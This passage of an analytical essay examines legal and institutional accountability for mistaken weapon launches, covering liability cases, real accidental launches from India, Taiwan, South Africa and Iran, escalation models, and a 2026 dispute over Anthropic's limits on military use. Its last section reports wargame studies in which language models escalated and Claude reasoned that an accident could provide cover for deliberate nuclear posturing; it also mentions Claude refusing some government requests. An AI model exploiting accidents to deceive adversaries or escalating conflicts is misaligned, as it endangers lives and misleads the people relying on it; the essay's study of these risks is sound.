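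Relatives of the Iran Air passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. American law lets people sue the government for some wrongs but excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied this exclusion and dismissed the claims against the government. Congress had not declared war, but the court held that the exclusion applied because the *Vincennes* was in combat. It also dismissed the claims against the companies, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against. The court reached both results even though the crew had fired by mistake.

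The United States told the UN talks that accountability for autonomous weapons stays with human beings, including "those who design or approve the systems", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). After *Boyle* and *Koohi*, however, foreign victims will seldom win lawsuits to enforce that accountability. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that civil law, like criminal law, does not guarantee adequate accountability.

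European law may be more favourable to victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It has no general exemption for weapons and no equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if a defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a ministry's contract specifications probably do not count. No court has yet applied the directive to a weapon, and victims outside the EU would first have to show that the law of an EU country governs their claim. The EU's AI Act will not help them, since it excludes systems exclusively for military use.

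Britain also protects combat decisions from negligence claims, but its Supreme Court has interpreted the protection narrowly. In 2003 a British Challenger tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake. The claimants blamed the Ministry of Defence for failing to provide identification equipment and adequate recognition training. In 2013 the court let their case go ahead because combat immunity does not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield. The claim was against a ministry rather than a manufacturer, but the same distinction would allow judges to examine a console's design without judging what a soldier did under fire.

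### Prosecuting engineers and companies

Criminal charges are harder to bring. An engineer usually finishes work years before the attack, perhaps before there is any armed conflict, and does not know who will use the weapon or where. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a war crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Selling a product that might go wrong does not meet that test. The ICC also cannot try companies.

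The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat is an exception. He supplied Saddam Hussein's government with chemicals for making mustard gas, and in 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. Supplying a weapon can therefore be criminal, but van Anraat knew what the chemicals were for, and Iraq used the gas deliberately. Veldmark, by contrast, sold an air-defence battery that was not supposed to fire on patrol aircraft.

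National laws on negligent killing are a more realistic basis for prosecution, particularly if an engineer falsified test results. Some countries can convict companies as well. The British offence of corporate manslaughter requires a gross breach of a duty of care, and the way senior managers ran the company must have been a substantial part of that breach. A fault that arises from many small decisions by different teams would rarely qualify if none of the decisions was outrageous.

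### What suppliers can settle by contract

A supplier and an army can agree by contract on permitted uses, the errors the supplier must disclose, who may modify the software, and who bears the cost if something goes wrong. The contract cannot take away the rights of victims who never signed it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over permitted uses.

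American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He told its representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

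Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a designation that can exclude a business from military contracts. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law, not a company's terms of service, decide how the armed forces fight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies,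 Thayer (2026) argued that a commander faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law defines a supply chain risk in terms of sabotage and other manipulation of a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority thought this covered a supplier without hostile intentions, while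 Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited it to deception and subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

The majority's fear is reasonable for AI in general, because a model's training can make it refuse an instruction. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The fear is less convincing when applied to Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon. Lin found that these were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. By the time she ruled, the government had also backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in national security systems.

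The designation may be overturned. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

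The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) applies to suppliers generally. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year.

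The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That goes slightly further than the text, which is about the capability to prevent use. A written restriction that the supplier cannot technically enforce may not be such a capability, although a right to cancel the contract might be.

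The terms also affect who should pay for an error. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery would normally want to correct it or switch the product off. Under NSPM-11 it would need the government's approval, so if it reported the fault and officials refused the correction, those officials should bear most of the responsibility. Amodei's warnings about reliability would also matter under *Boyle*, because a supplier that has told the government what its software cannot do has met one condition of the defence. Even if a supplier loses the argument over permitted uses, it can therefore still protect itself by disclosing known errors in writing.

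### Who pays for the patrol aircraft

Halvia should pay Torrin regardless of what Veldmark did, because Halvia's forces destroyed an aircraft that was not attacking. If Halvia insists that the mistake was reasonable, the two governments may settle on an *ex gratia* payment. Torrin would normally receive the money and pass it on to the families.

The families' chances against Veldmark depend on the governing law and on what Veldmark knew. The table assumes that Halvia approved precise specifications, that the battery met them, and that the *Koohi* exclusion does not apply, since the two states were at peace.

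| What Veldmark knew and said | Families' claim under American rules | Families' claim under EU rules | Halvia's claim against Veldmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the error and concealed it | Possible: the *Boyle* defence fails | Strong | Strong |
| Told Halvia about the error | Barred by *Boyle* | Possible: a warning does not necessarily make the design safe | Weak: Halvia accepted the risk |
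| Did not know, despite thorough testing | Barred by *Boyle* | Possible, unless existing knowledge could not have revealed the defect | Depends on whether the contract guaranteed an error rate |

If Veldmark tested thoroughly and found no defect, the American rules leave the families dependent on Halvia for compensation. Under the European rules, Veldmark can avoid liability only by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, not just that its own engineers missed it. Veldmark would probably insure against that risk and raise its price, in which case Halvian taxpayers would still pay much of the cost.

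## Accidental launches and who was blamed for them

Colonel Renn and Veldmark are invented, but four real cases between 2007 and 2022 show whom armed forces blamed when weapons fired by accident or at the wrong target, and how much they made public. None of these weapons used modern AI to choose its target. Crews in India and Taiwan launched missiles by accident during exercises, and an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa malfunctioned and killed nine soldiers. Iran's shooting down of Flight PS752 was a mistaken engagement, because the crew meant to fire but took an airliner for a cruise missile.

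### India's BrahMos missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force crew fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed jointly by India and Russia. It carried no warhead. According to the Pakistani air force's account, relayed in The Wire's *India Needs to Come Clean on Accidental Firing of Missile*, the missile flew south-west inside India, reaching almost three times the speed of sound, then turned north-west and spent about half its flight over Pakistan. Businessworld's *Commanding Officer, Others To Blame For Accidentally Firing BrahMos Missile Into Pakistan* reports that it came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres across the border. It hit a wall and killed nobody.

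Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India acknowledged the launch only the next day. According to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022), the Indian defence ministry called it "deeply regrettable" and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked why India had not told it at once, why the missile had turned, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, and whether India kept its missiles ready to fire during maintenance. It also demanded a joint investigation, but India investigated alone.

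The Indian government soon replaced its first explanation. In August the air force announced that it had dismissed three officers for causing the launch by departing from standard procedures, according to Janes (2022). A fuller account emerged only in March 2024, because one of the three had sued. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reproduces an Economic Times report on the air force's reply to the Delhi High Court.

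According to that reply, a mobile launcher was due to travel in a road convoy as part of an inspection. "Combat connectors" joined each missile to a junction box on the launcher. The convoy commander should have made sure that the crew disconnected them before setting off, but they stayed attached. The launcher's commander then performed what the inquiry called an "unsafe act of launching", apparently while the crew were simulating a mission. With the connectors still attached, a real missile left the launcher.

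The court of inquiry examined 16 witnesses. It blamed Group Captain Saurabh Gupta, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma and Squadron Leader Pranjal Singh. It found that the crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander. It put the cost to the government at about 249 million rupees (roughly $3 million).

The government dismissed the three men under the "President's pleasure" clause, which allowed it to end their service without a trial. The air force had not done this for 23 years. It told the court that a court martial was "inexpedient" because other countries wanted to know the practical details of the firing. It added that even the ordinary dismissal procedure would have made secret matters public. Secrecy about a missile is a legitimate concern, but it meant that the officers had no open hearing and Pakistan had little evidence to examine.

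Sharma, the unit's engineering officer, challenged his dismissal in 2023. According to NDTV, he said he had followed the procedures completely. He blamed Singh and a more senior officer, Air Commodore J.T. Kurien, for overriding safety messages on the screen and ignoring a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force replied that Kurien was not responsible for the unit's operations and that Sharma had been inside the launcher, watching everything the operations officer did.

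Sharma's next filing raised questions about the unit's procedures and training. As The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reported, he said that:

- the written procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles after a routine check;
- the commanding officer had briefed the crew on a mission with one missile, but the crew then demonstrated one with three, and nobody told Sharma about the change;
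- the air force appointed launcher commanders after only limited operator training and had no selection criteria for them.

Sharma has an interest in spreading the blame, but if he is right about the procedure, the air force dismissed people for neglecting a task it had never clearly assigned to anyone. Soon after the launch, the defence minister told parliament that the government would review its procedures for handling missiles.

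No judgment in the case is known. The Delhi High Court's latest known order, *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), is dated 7 April 2025. It records that neither side had filed written submissions and postpones the case to 4 September 2025.

Pakistan rejected India's attempt to close the matter by dismissing three officers. Its government argued that serious technical lapses "cannot be covered up beneath the veneer of individual human error", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Some Pakistani analysts doubted that the launch was an accident. Hassan (2024) argued in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* that India had other reasons for it.

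An accident could explain even the most suspicious detail, the missile's turn towards Pakistan. A cruise missile follows the route loaded into it, and a crew rehearsing an attack on Pakistan might well load a realistic one. The best evidence for an accident is that Sharma calls the launch one, although he has lost his career and accuses a superior of recklessness. By the air force's own account, he saw what happened in the launcher.

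Pakistan's complaint about technical lapses is harder to dismiss. The Wire reported that it was unclear whether the inquiry would include an independent technical audit of the missile system. If Sharma described the warnings accurately, the designers had allowed a crew to override them while a live missile was connected. An audit could have established whether the launcher should have blocked the command.

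### Taiwan's Hsiung Feng III missile, 2016

A similar mistake had happened in Taiwan six years earlier. On 1 July 2016, the crew of a naval corvette docked in Kaohsiung were preparing for an exercise with what was meant to be a simulated test. Petty Officer Second Class Kao Chia-chun launched a real Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, in the direction of China. It went through a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring three of his crew.

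As in India, someone had connected a missile that should have been disconnected. The defence ministry found that Kao had attached unnecessary "fire plugs", which carry launch orders to the launcher, according to Chen Wei-han's *MND explains cause of missile incident*. Kao's supervisor, Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, had reportedly ordered four missiles into combat mode, according to The Maritime Executive's *Three Officers Indicted for Deadly Missile Accident* (2016). Prosecutors found that Kao was then alone in the control room for up to seven minutes and decided to practise without a supervisor, Space Daily's *Missile practice caused deadly Taiwan misfire* reported.

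The Kaohsiung District Court convicted three men of causing death by negligence, the Liberty Times reported. It sentenced Kao, who launched the missile, to 18 months in prison, his supervisor Chen Ming-hsiu to two years, and Lieutenant Junior Grade Hsu Po-wei to 14 months. In June 2018 an appeal court reduced Chen's sentence to 21 months and left the other two unchanged. The Control Yuan, a state body that investigates officials, had begun impeachment proceedings against nine naval officers that February, after a second vote.

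Prosecutors consulted a missile expert. They also planned to re-enact the launch on board the ship and compare the crew's actions with the manual written by the missile's developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, according to the broadcaster PTS. That comparison could show what the crew had done wrong, but not whether the manual or the equipment was also at fault. A launch required five steps, and it remains unclear from the case why the designers let one unsupervised petty officer complete them all.

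### South Africa's anti-aircraft gun, 2007

In the South African case, investigators blamed the machine. On 12 October 2007, soldiers at the army's training centre in Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, were using live ammunition for the first time in an exercise. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart. One of them fired for one-eighth of a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

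The gun was computerised, and journalists quickly suspected its software. In *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), The Register asked whether a "software glitch" was to blame. But a military board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, traced the accident to a mechanical failure involving the lever that selects hand or motor operation and the mechanism that turns the gun sideways, Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota*. The police also attributed the accident to a mechanical error and ruled out both a software fault and human negligence, according to Engelbrecht (2008) in *Software acquitted*.

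The government called the deaths an accident, as there was no negligence to punish. A parliamentary answer published by the People's Assembly states that each bereaved family had received 6,000 rand for the funeral and other expenses, and the families of the injured 3,000 rand for travel. The money did not come from public funds. The army had stopped firing all its 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns until it knew the cause.

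The soldiers' union demanded that independent ballistics experts check and certify the guns, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). In January 2008 an opposition party accused the defence minister of breaking a promise of transparency because the government had not released the board's finished report. Eight days later the minister announced the board's main findings. A mechanical failure just after a repair raises questions about the repair, and outsiders could check the finding of "no negligence" only with the full evidence.

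### Iran and Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American forces. Expecting retaliation, they placed Tor-M1 air-defence vehicles around Tehran, one of them under a regular airliner route. Iran left its airspace open. At 6:12 a.m. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran. About two minutes later, the crew of the vehicle under the airliner route fired a missile at it, then fired another half a minute later. All 176 people on board died.

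These details come from the International Court of Justice's *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), in which Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom set out their case against Iran. It is one side's pleading, but it relies on Iranian documents for much of the chronology. According to the application, a joint civil and military coordination centre had received the flight plan, and Iranian officials had authorised the flight about twenty minutes before an Iranian crew treated it as an attacker and fired.

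Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted on 11 January that it had shot the plane down and blamed human error. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had mistaken the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile and fired without the required permission from his superiors. Iran's final accident report in 2021 attributed the shooting to a misaligned radar and the operator's error, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Iran taken to World Court over downing of passenger plane*. The crew decided to fire, even if they lacked permission, so this was not an accidental launch like those in India and Taiwan.

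A Canadian government team placed responsibility higher up, concluding in June 2021 that decisions and omissions by civilian and military officials had led to the disaster and that Iran's command system had failed to prevent the launches. It found no evidence of premeditation. An Ontario court had ruled in May 2021 that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and it later awarded several families 107 million Canadian dollars. The government team's finding is the better guide to what happened, because Iran did not take part in the court case and nobody contested the families' evidence.

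Iran tried ten members of its armed forces in a military court closed to the public, which reportedly convicted all ten in April 2023. It sentenced the vehicle's commander to 13 years in prison for an offence resembling negligent killing and found the others guilty of lesser charges, including disobeying orders. No senior official stood trial. Iran's government had set aside $150,000 for each victim's family, but the four states still want full compensation, a public apology and a transparent prosecution.

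They are pursuing Iran in two international proceedings, both of which have stalled over jurisdiction:

- The case they brought to the ICJ in July 2023 relies on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty against attacks on civil aviation. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) concerns Iran's preliminary objections, which suspended argument on the substance.
- In January 2024 they complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that Iran had used weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. The Council accepted jurisdiction in March 2025. Iran appealed to the ICJ the following month, according to the International Court of Justice (2025), and the Council paused its proceedings.

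The four states answered Iran's appeal on 27 March 2026. According to UK Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2026), the British government said in November that it expected the court to publish that answer when oral proceedings opened, which implies they had not yet begun. In 2022 the victims' families also asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to examine the case. The prosecutor has announced no investigation, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, published by the families' association. Nearly seven years after the shooting, no international body has decided whether Iran broke the law.

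If the judges reach the substance of the case, the nature of the error could matter a great deal, because the Montreal Convention deals with "unlawful and intentional" attacks. The crew intended to destroy what was on their radar but, according to Iran, did not know it was an airliner. Before the ICAO Council, the four states rely on a rule that simply forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, which may suit a mistaken attack better.

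### How far the blame went

| | BrahMos | Hsiung Feng III | South African gun | PS752 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official cause | Officers departed from procedure | Crew errors and breaches of procedure | Mechanical failure | Misaligned radar and operator's error |
| Who was punished | Three officers dismissed, the highest a group captain | Three men sentenced to prison, the highest a junior lieutenant | Nobody | Ten servicemen convicted; no senior officials tried |
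| Scrutiny of the manufacturer | No known independent audit | Developer's manual used to judge the crew | Board examined the gun, but announced no fault by its maker | None known |
| What the public learned | Brief statements, then details from a lawsuit | Ministry's findings and court rulings | Main findings, announced by the minister | Accident report; closed trial |

Blame usually fell on people close to the launcher. Some of them had clearly made serious mistakes, so not all of them fit what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. But the official findings contained little about the people who had designed controls that allowed a real launch during a drill, or who had let airliners keep flying over a missile crew on alert. The nine impeachment cases in Taiwan were the main exception.

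Taiwan also gave the fullest public explanation, perhaps because the victim was its own citizen and civilian prosecutors handled the case. In the other three countries, the armed forces or the government controlled most of the evidence. Bulldozers had cleared the main crash site by the time Iran admitted shooting down the plane, and Iran took more than six months to send the flight recorders to France for analysis. In March 2026 the ICAO Council adopted new rules on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, effective November 2028, but no comparable rules cover an army investigating its own missile.

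### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The Indian and Taiwanese crews, like the Patriot officer in 2003, misunderstood or ignored the state their weapons were in. Autonomy makes this kind of confusion more dangerous. Someone still had to give the command to launch the connected BrahMos, whereas an autonomous battery left live by mistake can launch at the next radar track that matches its target description. A physical lock that prevents any simulation while a live missile is connected would help in either case, even if someone didn't follow the manual.

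PS752 also shows how much safety depends on decisions made before anyone identifies a target. Closing the airspace or moving the Tor vehicle away from the flight path would have protected the airliner even though the radar was misaligned and the operator acted hastily. The same precautions would work if software identified the target.

The way India, Taiwan and Iran assigned blame applies less well here, because each government could identify someone who had broken a procedure. Prosecutors in Kaohsiung could compare Kao's actions with a manual. Sergeant Aro broke no rule by failing to identify an aircraft from a symbol on a screen, and Colonel Renn may have used automatic mode exactly as Halvian regulations allowed. If so, investigators would have to examine the regulations, the testing and the software, none of which received much public attention in the Indian, Taiwanese or Iranian cases.

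The South African accident is the closest precedent for a mistake in which nobody broke a procedure. Once investigators had blamed the machine, there was nobody to punish, and the public had to rely on a minister's summary. A software error could end the same way but would be harder for outsiders to check. Engineers can inspect a failed lever, but to explain why a classifier mistook a patrol aircraft for an attacker, they would need the sensor recordings, the exact software version and the test results. Halvia would need to preserve all of these before naming a cause, since India changed its first explanation after its own inquiry reported.

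## How a mistaken attack can lead to escalation

Torrin's government has to respond to the loss of its patrol aircraft long before Halvia's investigators can explain why the battery fired. In the first hour, it may know only that the aircraft disappeared from radar near the coast of a country it already distrusts. If it concludes that Halvia has started a war and acts on that belief, the classification error may lead to far more than nine deaths.

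### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defined escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. States often escalate deliberately, but escalation is accidental when it starts with an act nobody intended, such as a pilot bombing the wrong target. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that its enemy will see the act as crossing a threshold.

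Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) examines how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could escalate without either side intending it. NATO commanders might attack Soviet radars, air defences and submarines for ordinary military reasons. Even if nobody made a technical mistake, these attacks could weaken the Soviet nuclear forces or their ability to see an attack coming, and Soviet leaders might think NATO was preparing to disarm them.

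One crisis can include both accidental and inadvertent escalation. The Halvian battery fired in error, so any escalation that follows from the shot begins accidentally. Torrin might then destroy the battery's radar as a limited reprisal. If Halvia relies on that radar to warn it of air raids, it may mistake the strike for the start of one, and Torrin will have escalated inadvertently. If Torrin instead chooses full-scale war because it wrongly believes Halvia planned the shooting, the escalation is deliberate.

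### From the launch to the second response

Several decisions normally separate an error from a war, and autonomy affects each of them differently.

Autonomy can make mistaken launches more likely to happen together. Suppose Halvia has 20 batteries on alert, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch on a given night. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more in one night is about 1 in 5,300. But batteries that run the same software may share a flaw, such as one that appears only in certain weather. The chance of several launches in one night could then be close to 1 in 1,000, and to Torrin they would look like a coordinated attack.

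Both governments then have to find out what has happened. Torrin's radar operators may have tracked the missile, or they may know only that the aircraft has stopped transmitting, which could also mean a crash. A person who fires a missile knows about it, but a commander who releases several weapons to search a wide area may not learn for some time that one of them has attacked something. If Torrin retaliates in the meantime, Halvia's ministers may think they are under unprovoked attack.

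Next, Torrin has to judge whether anyone ordered the attack, based partly on how likely a deliberate attack and a mistake were beforehand. In a calm year, Torrin might put the chance of a deliberate attack on any given night at 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a mistaken launch at 1 in 10,000. If the two would look the same, a launch is then ten times as likely to be a mistake. In a crisis, the chance of a deliberate attack might be 1 in 100 and the chance of a mistake 1 in 1,000, so the same launch is ten times as likely to be deliberate. If Torrin knows that the battery was in automatic mode, it should consider a mistake more likely. But a government planning a surprise attack would also want its enemy to blame a software error, so Torrin may not find that explanation very reassuring.

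Torrin then chooses a response, which could range from a diplomatic protest to an attack on the battery. Waiting lets it learn more, but more people die if further attacks are coming. Automatic return fire removes this choice. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), if several countries adopt automatic retaliation, an accident or false alarm could grow into full-scale war before people intervene. The danger depends on what the automatic defence fires at. A ship's gun that destroys an incoming missile harms nobody on the other side, whereas a system that also fires at the launcher gives the other side a reason to retaliate.

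Finally, Halvia has to react to Torrin's response. A simple model shows why this step matters so much. Suppose each attack leads, on average, to *R* further attacks by the other side. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as *R* is less than 1. If *R* is 0.5, one error leads to two attacks in all. If *R* is 0.9, it leads to ten. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the expected exchange continues until people stop it or the weapons run out. The model ignores how severe each attack is. Still, it shows that automatic return fire could be dangerous even if it made the first error no more likely, because it raises *R*.

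### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2015 paper on human control with Horowitz, has compared this danger to a stock-market crash. On 6 May 2010 an investment company's program began selling a very large number of futures contracts tied to American share prices. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds. Although nobody had intended a crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

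Scharre argues that armies face the same competitive pressure as traders. Each side automates because speed gives it an advantage, which forces the other to speed up too. Rivals do not show each other their software, so nobody can test how the two systems will interact. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that people can't intervene in stock trading within milliseconds, and asked whether there could be "something like a flash war". In Foreign Policy (2018), he noted that regulators have installed circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have nothing similar.

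The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because no authority can halt two armies at once and nobody can undo the deaths. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, after which their price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

In other respects, the comparison overstates how quickly weapons could escalate a conflict. A trading program can send thousands of orders almost instantly and at almost no cost. A missile takes seconds or minutes to reach its target, and a battery holds only a few missiles before someone has to reload it. The battery can also attack only targets that are within range and match its target description. If Halvia's and Torrin's systems each took 20 seconds to return fire, they could exchange 30 shots in ten minutes, but only if both had enough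 missiles and suitable targets.

Two fleets of armed drones over the same strait could plausibly fight a short battle that nobody ordered. That battle would probably become a war only if the governments kept fighting after they learned what had happened. The flash war argument is therefore more convincing about how fighting could start than about how it would grow into a major war, unless automatic retaliation extended to targets well beyond the strait.

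The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that stock markets introduced after 2010. A market's circuit breaker stops all traders at once, but an army that pauses alone may leave itself exposed. Halvia could still set its own limit, such as having the battery leave automatic mode after a single launch until an officer switched it back. This would prevent a series of errors but weaken the defence against a real attack by several missiles.

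### Wargames and surveys

The most direct test of how machine speed affects escalation is the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also chose different autonomy settings to show resolve. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. But it called the study exploratory, and a single game can show only that such escalation is plausible, not how often it would happen or whether people deciding more slowly would have avoided it.

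In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two versions of the same crisis to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard an aircraft that is shot down. The 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams that played American planners. They had 30 minutes to respond after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams were told they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and three a similar aircraft with a crew of four.

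| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sent forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Discussed weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." These players still moved flights, threatened sanctions or staged shows of force. But after the crew died, an Army colonel said that the gloves were off.

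Seven teams are a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be pure chance. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving exactly those three the crewed version. In a follow-up survey of 158 American officers, respondents also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

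This supports the view that unmanned weapons can make crises safer, but the research is about attacks on machines. It does not show that people react more calmly when a machine kills members of their own forces, as in the coastal case. Katunia's attack was also deliberate, so the players did not have to judge whether it was an accident.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but make each confrontation less likely to escalate. Whether the world becomes safer depends on which effect is larger. If drones halved the chance that an incident escalates but tripled the number of incidents, the number of escalations would rise by 50%.

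Most survey experiments on autonomy have not tested how people react to an attack on their own country's forces. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, tested how the degree of autonomy affects Americans' support for using force and how much they blame drone operators when civilians are killed by mistake. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* extends the research on public support beyond the United States. Both studies concern the public of a country that might use the weapons. To learn how Torrin's voters would react, researchers would need to describe an attack on the respondents' own forces and vary whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

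*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) comes closer by asking British respondents about a foreign threat. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon, in some versions through an automated launch system. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. If so, leaders have a reason to switch on automatic launch systems during a crisis, as RAND's players did with conventional systems, even though reducing human control also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

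### Language models in simulated crises

Ministers deciding how to respond to an attack may soon rely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise reports and propose options. In an early test of how such models behave, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days and put each of five models in charge of all eight. All the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons.

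Instructions can greatly change how much a language model escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but a test of one model in ten simulations per condition is too little evidence for that, particularly since the nations still escalated somewhat. The test does show that the earlier results depended partly on how the researchers had phrased the task.

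Payne's experiment is the most relevant to accidents because he built them into the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. The affected side knew about the accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

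Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some models tried to exploit them. In one game, the opponent did not know that Claude's action had been an accident, and Claude reasoned that the accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government could reason the same way. Halvia might privately know that its battery had attacked by mistake and still decide that it was useful for Torrin to think Halvia was reckless.

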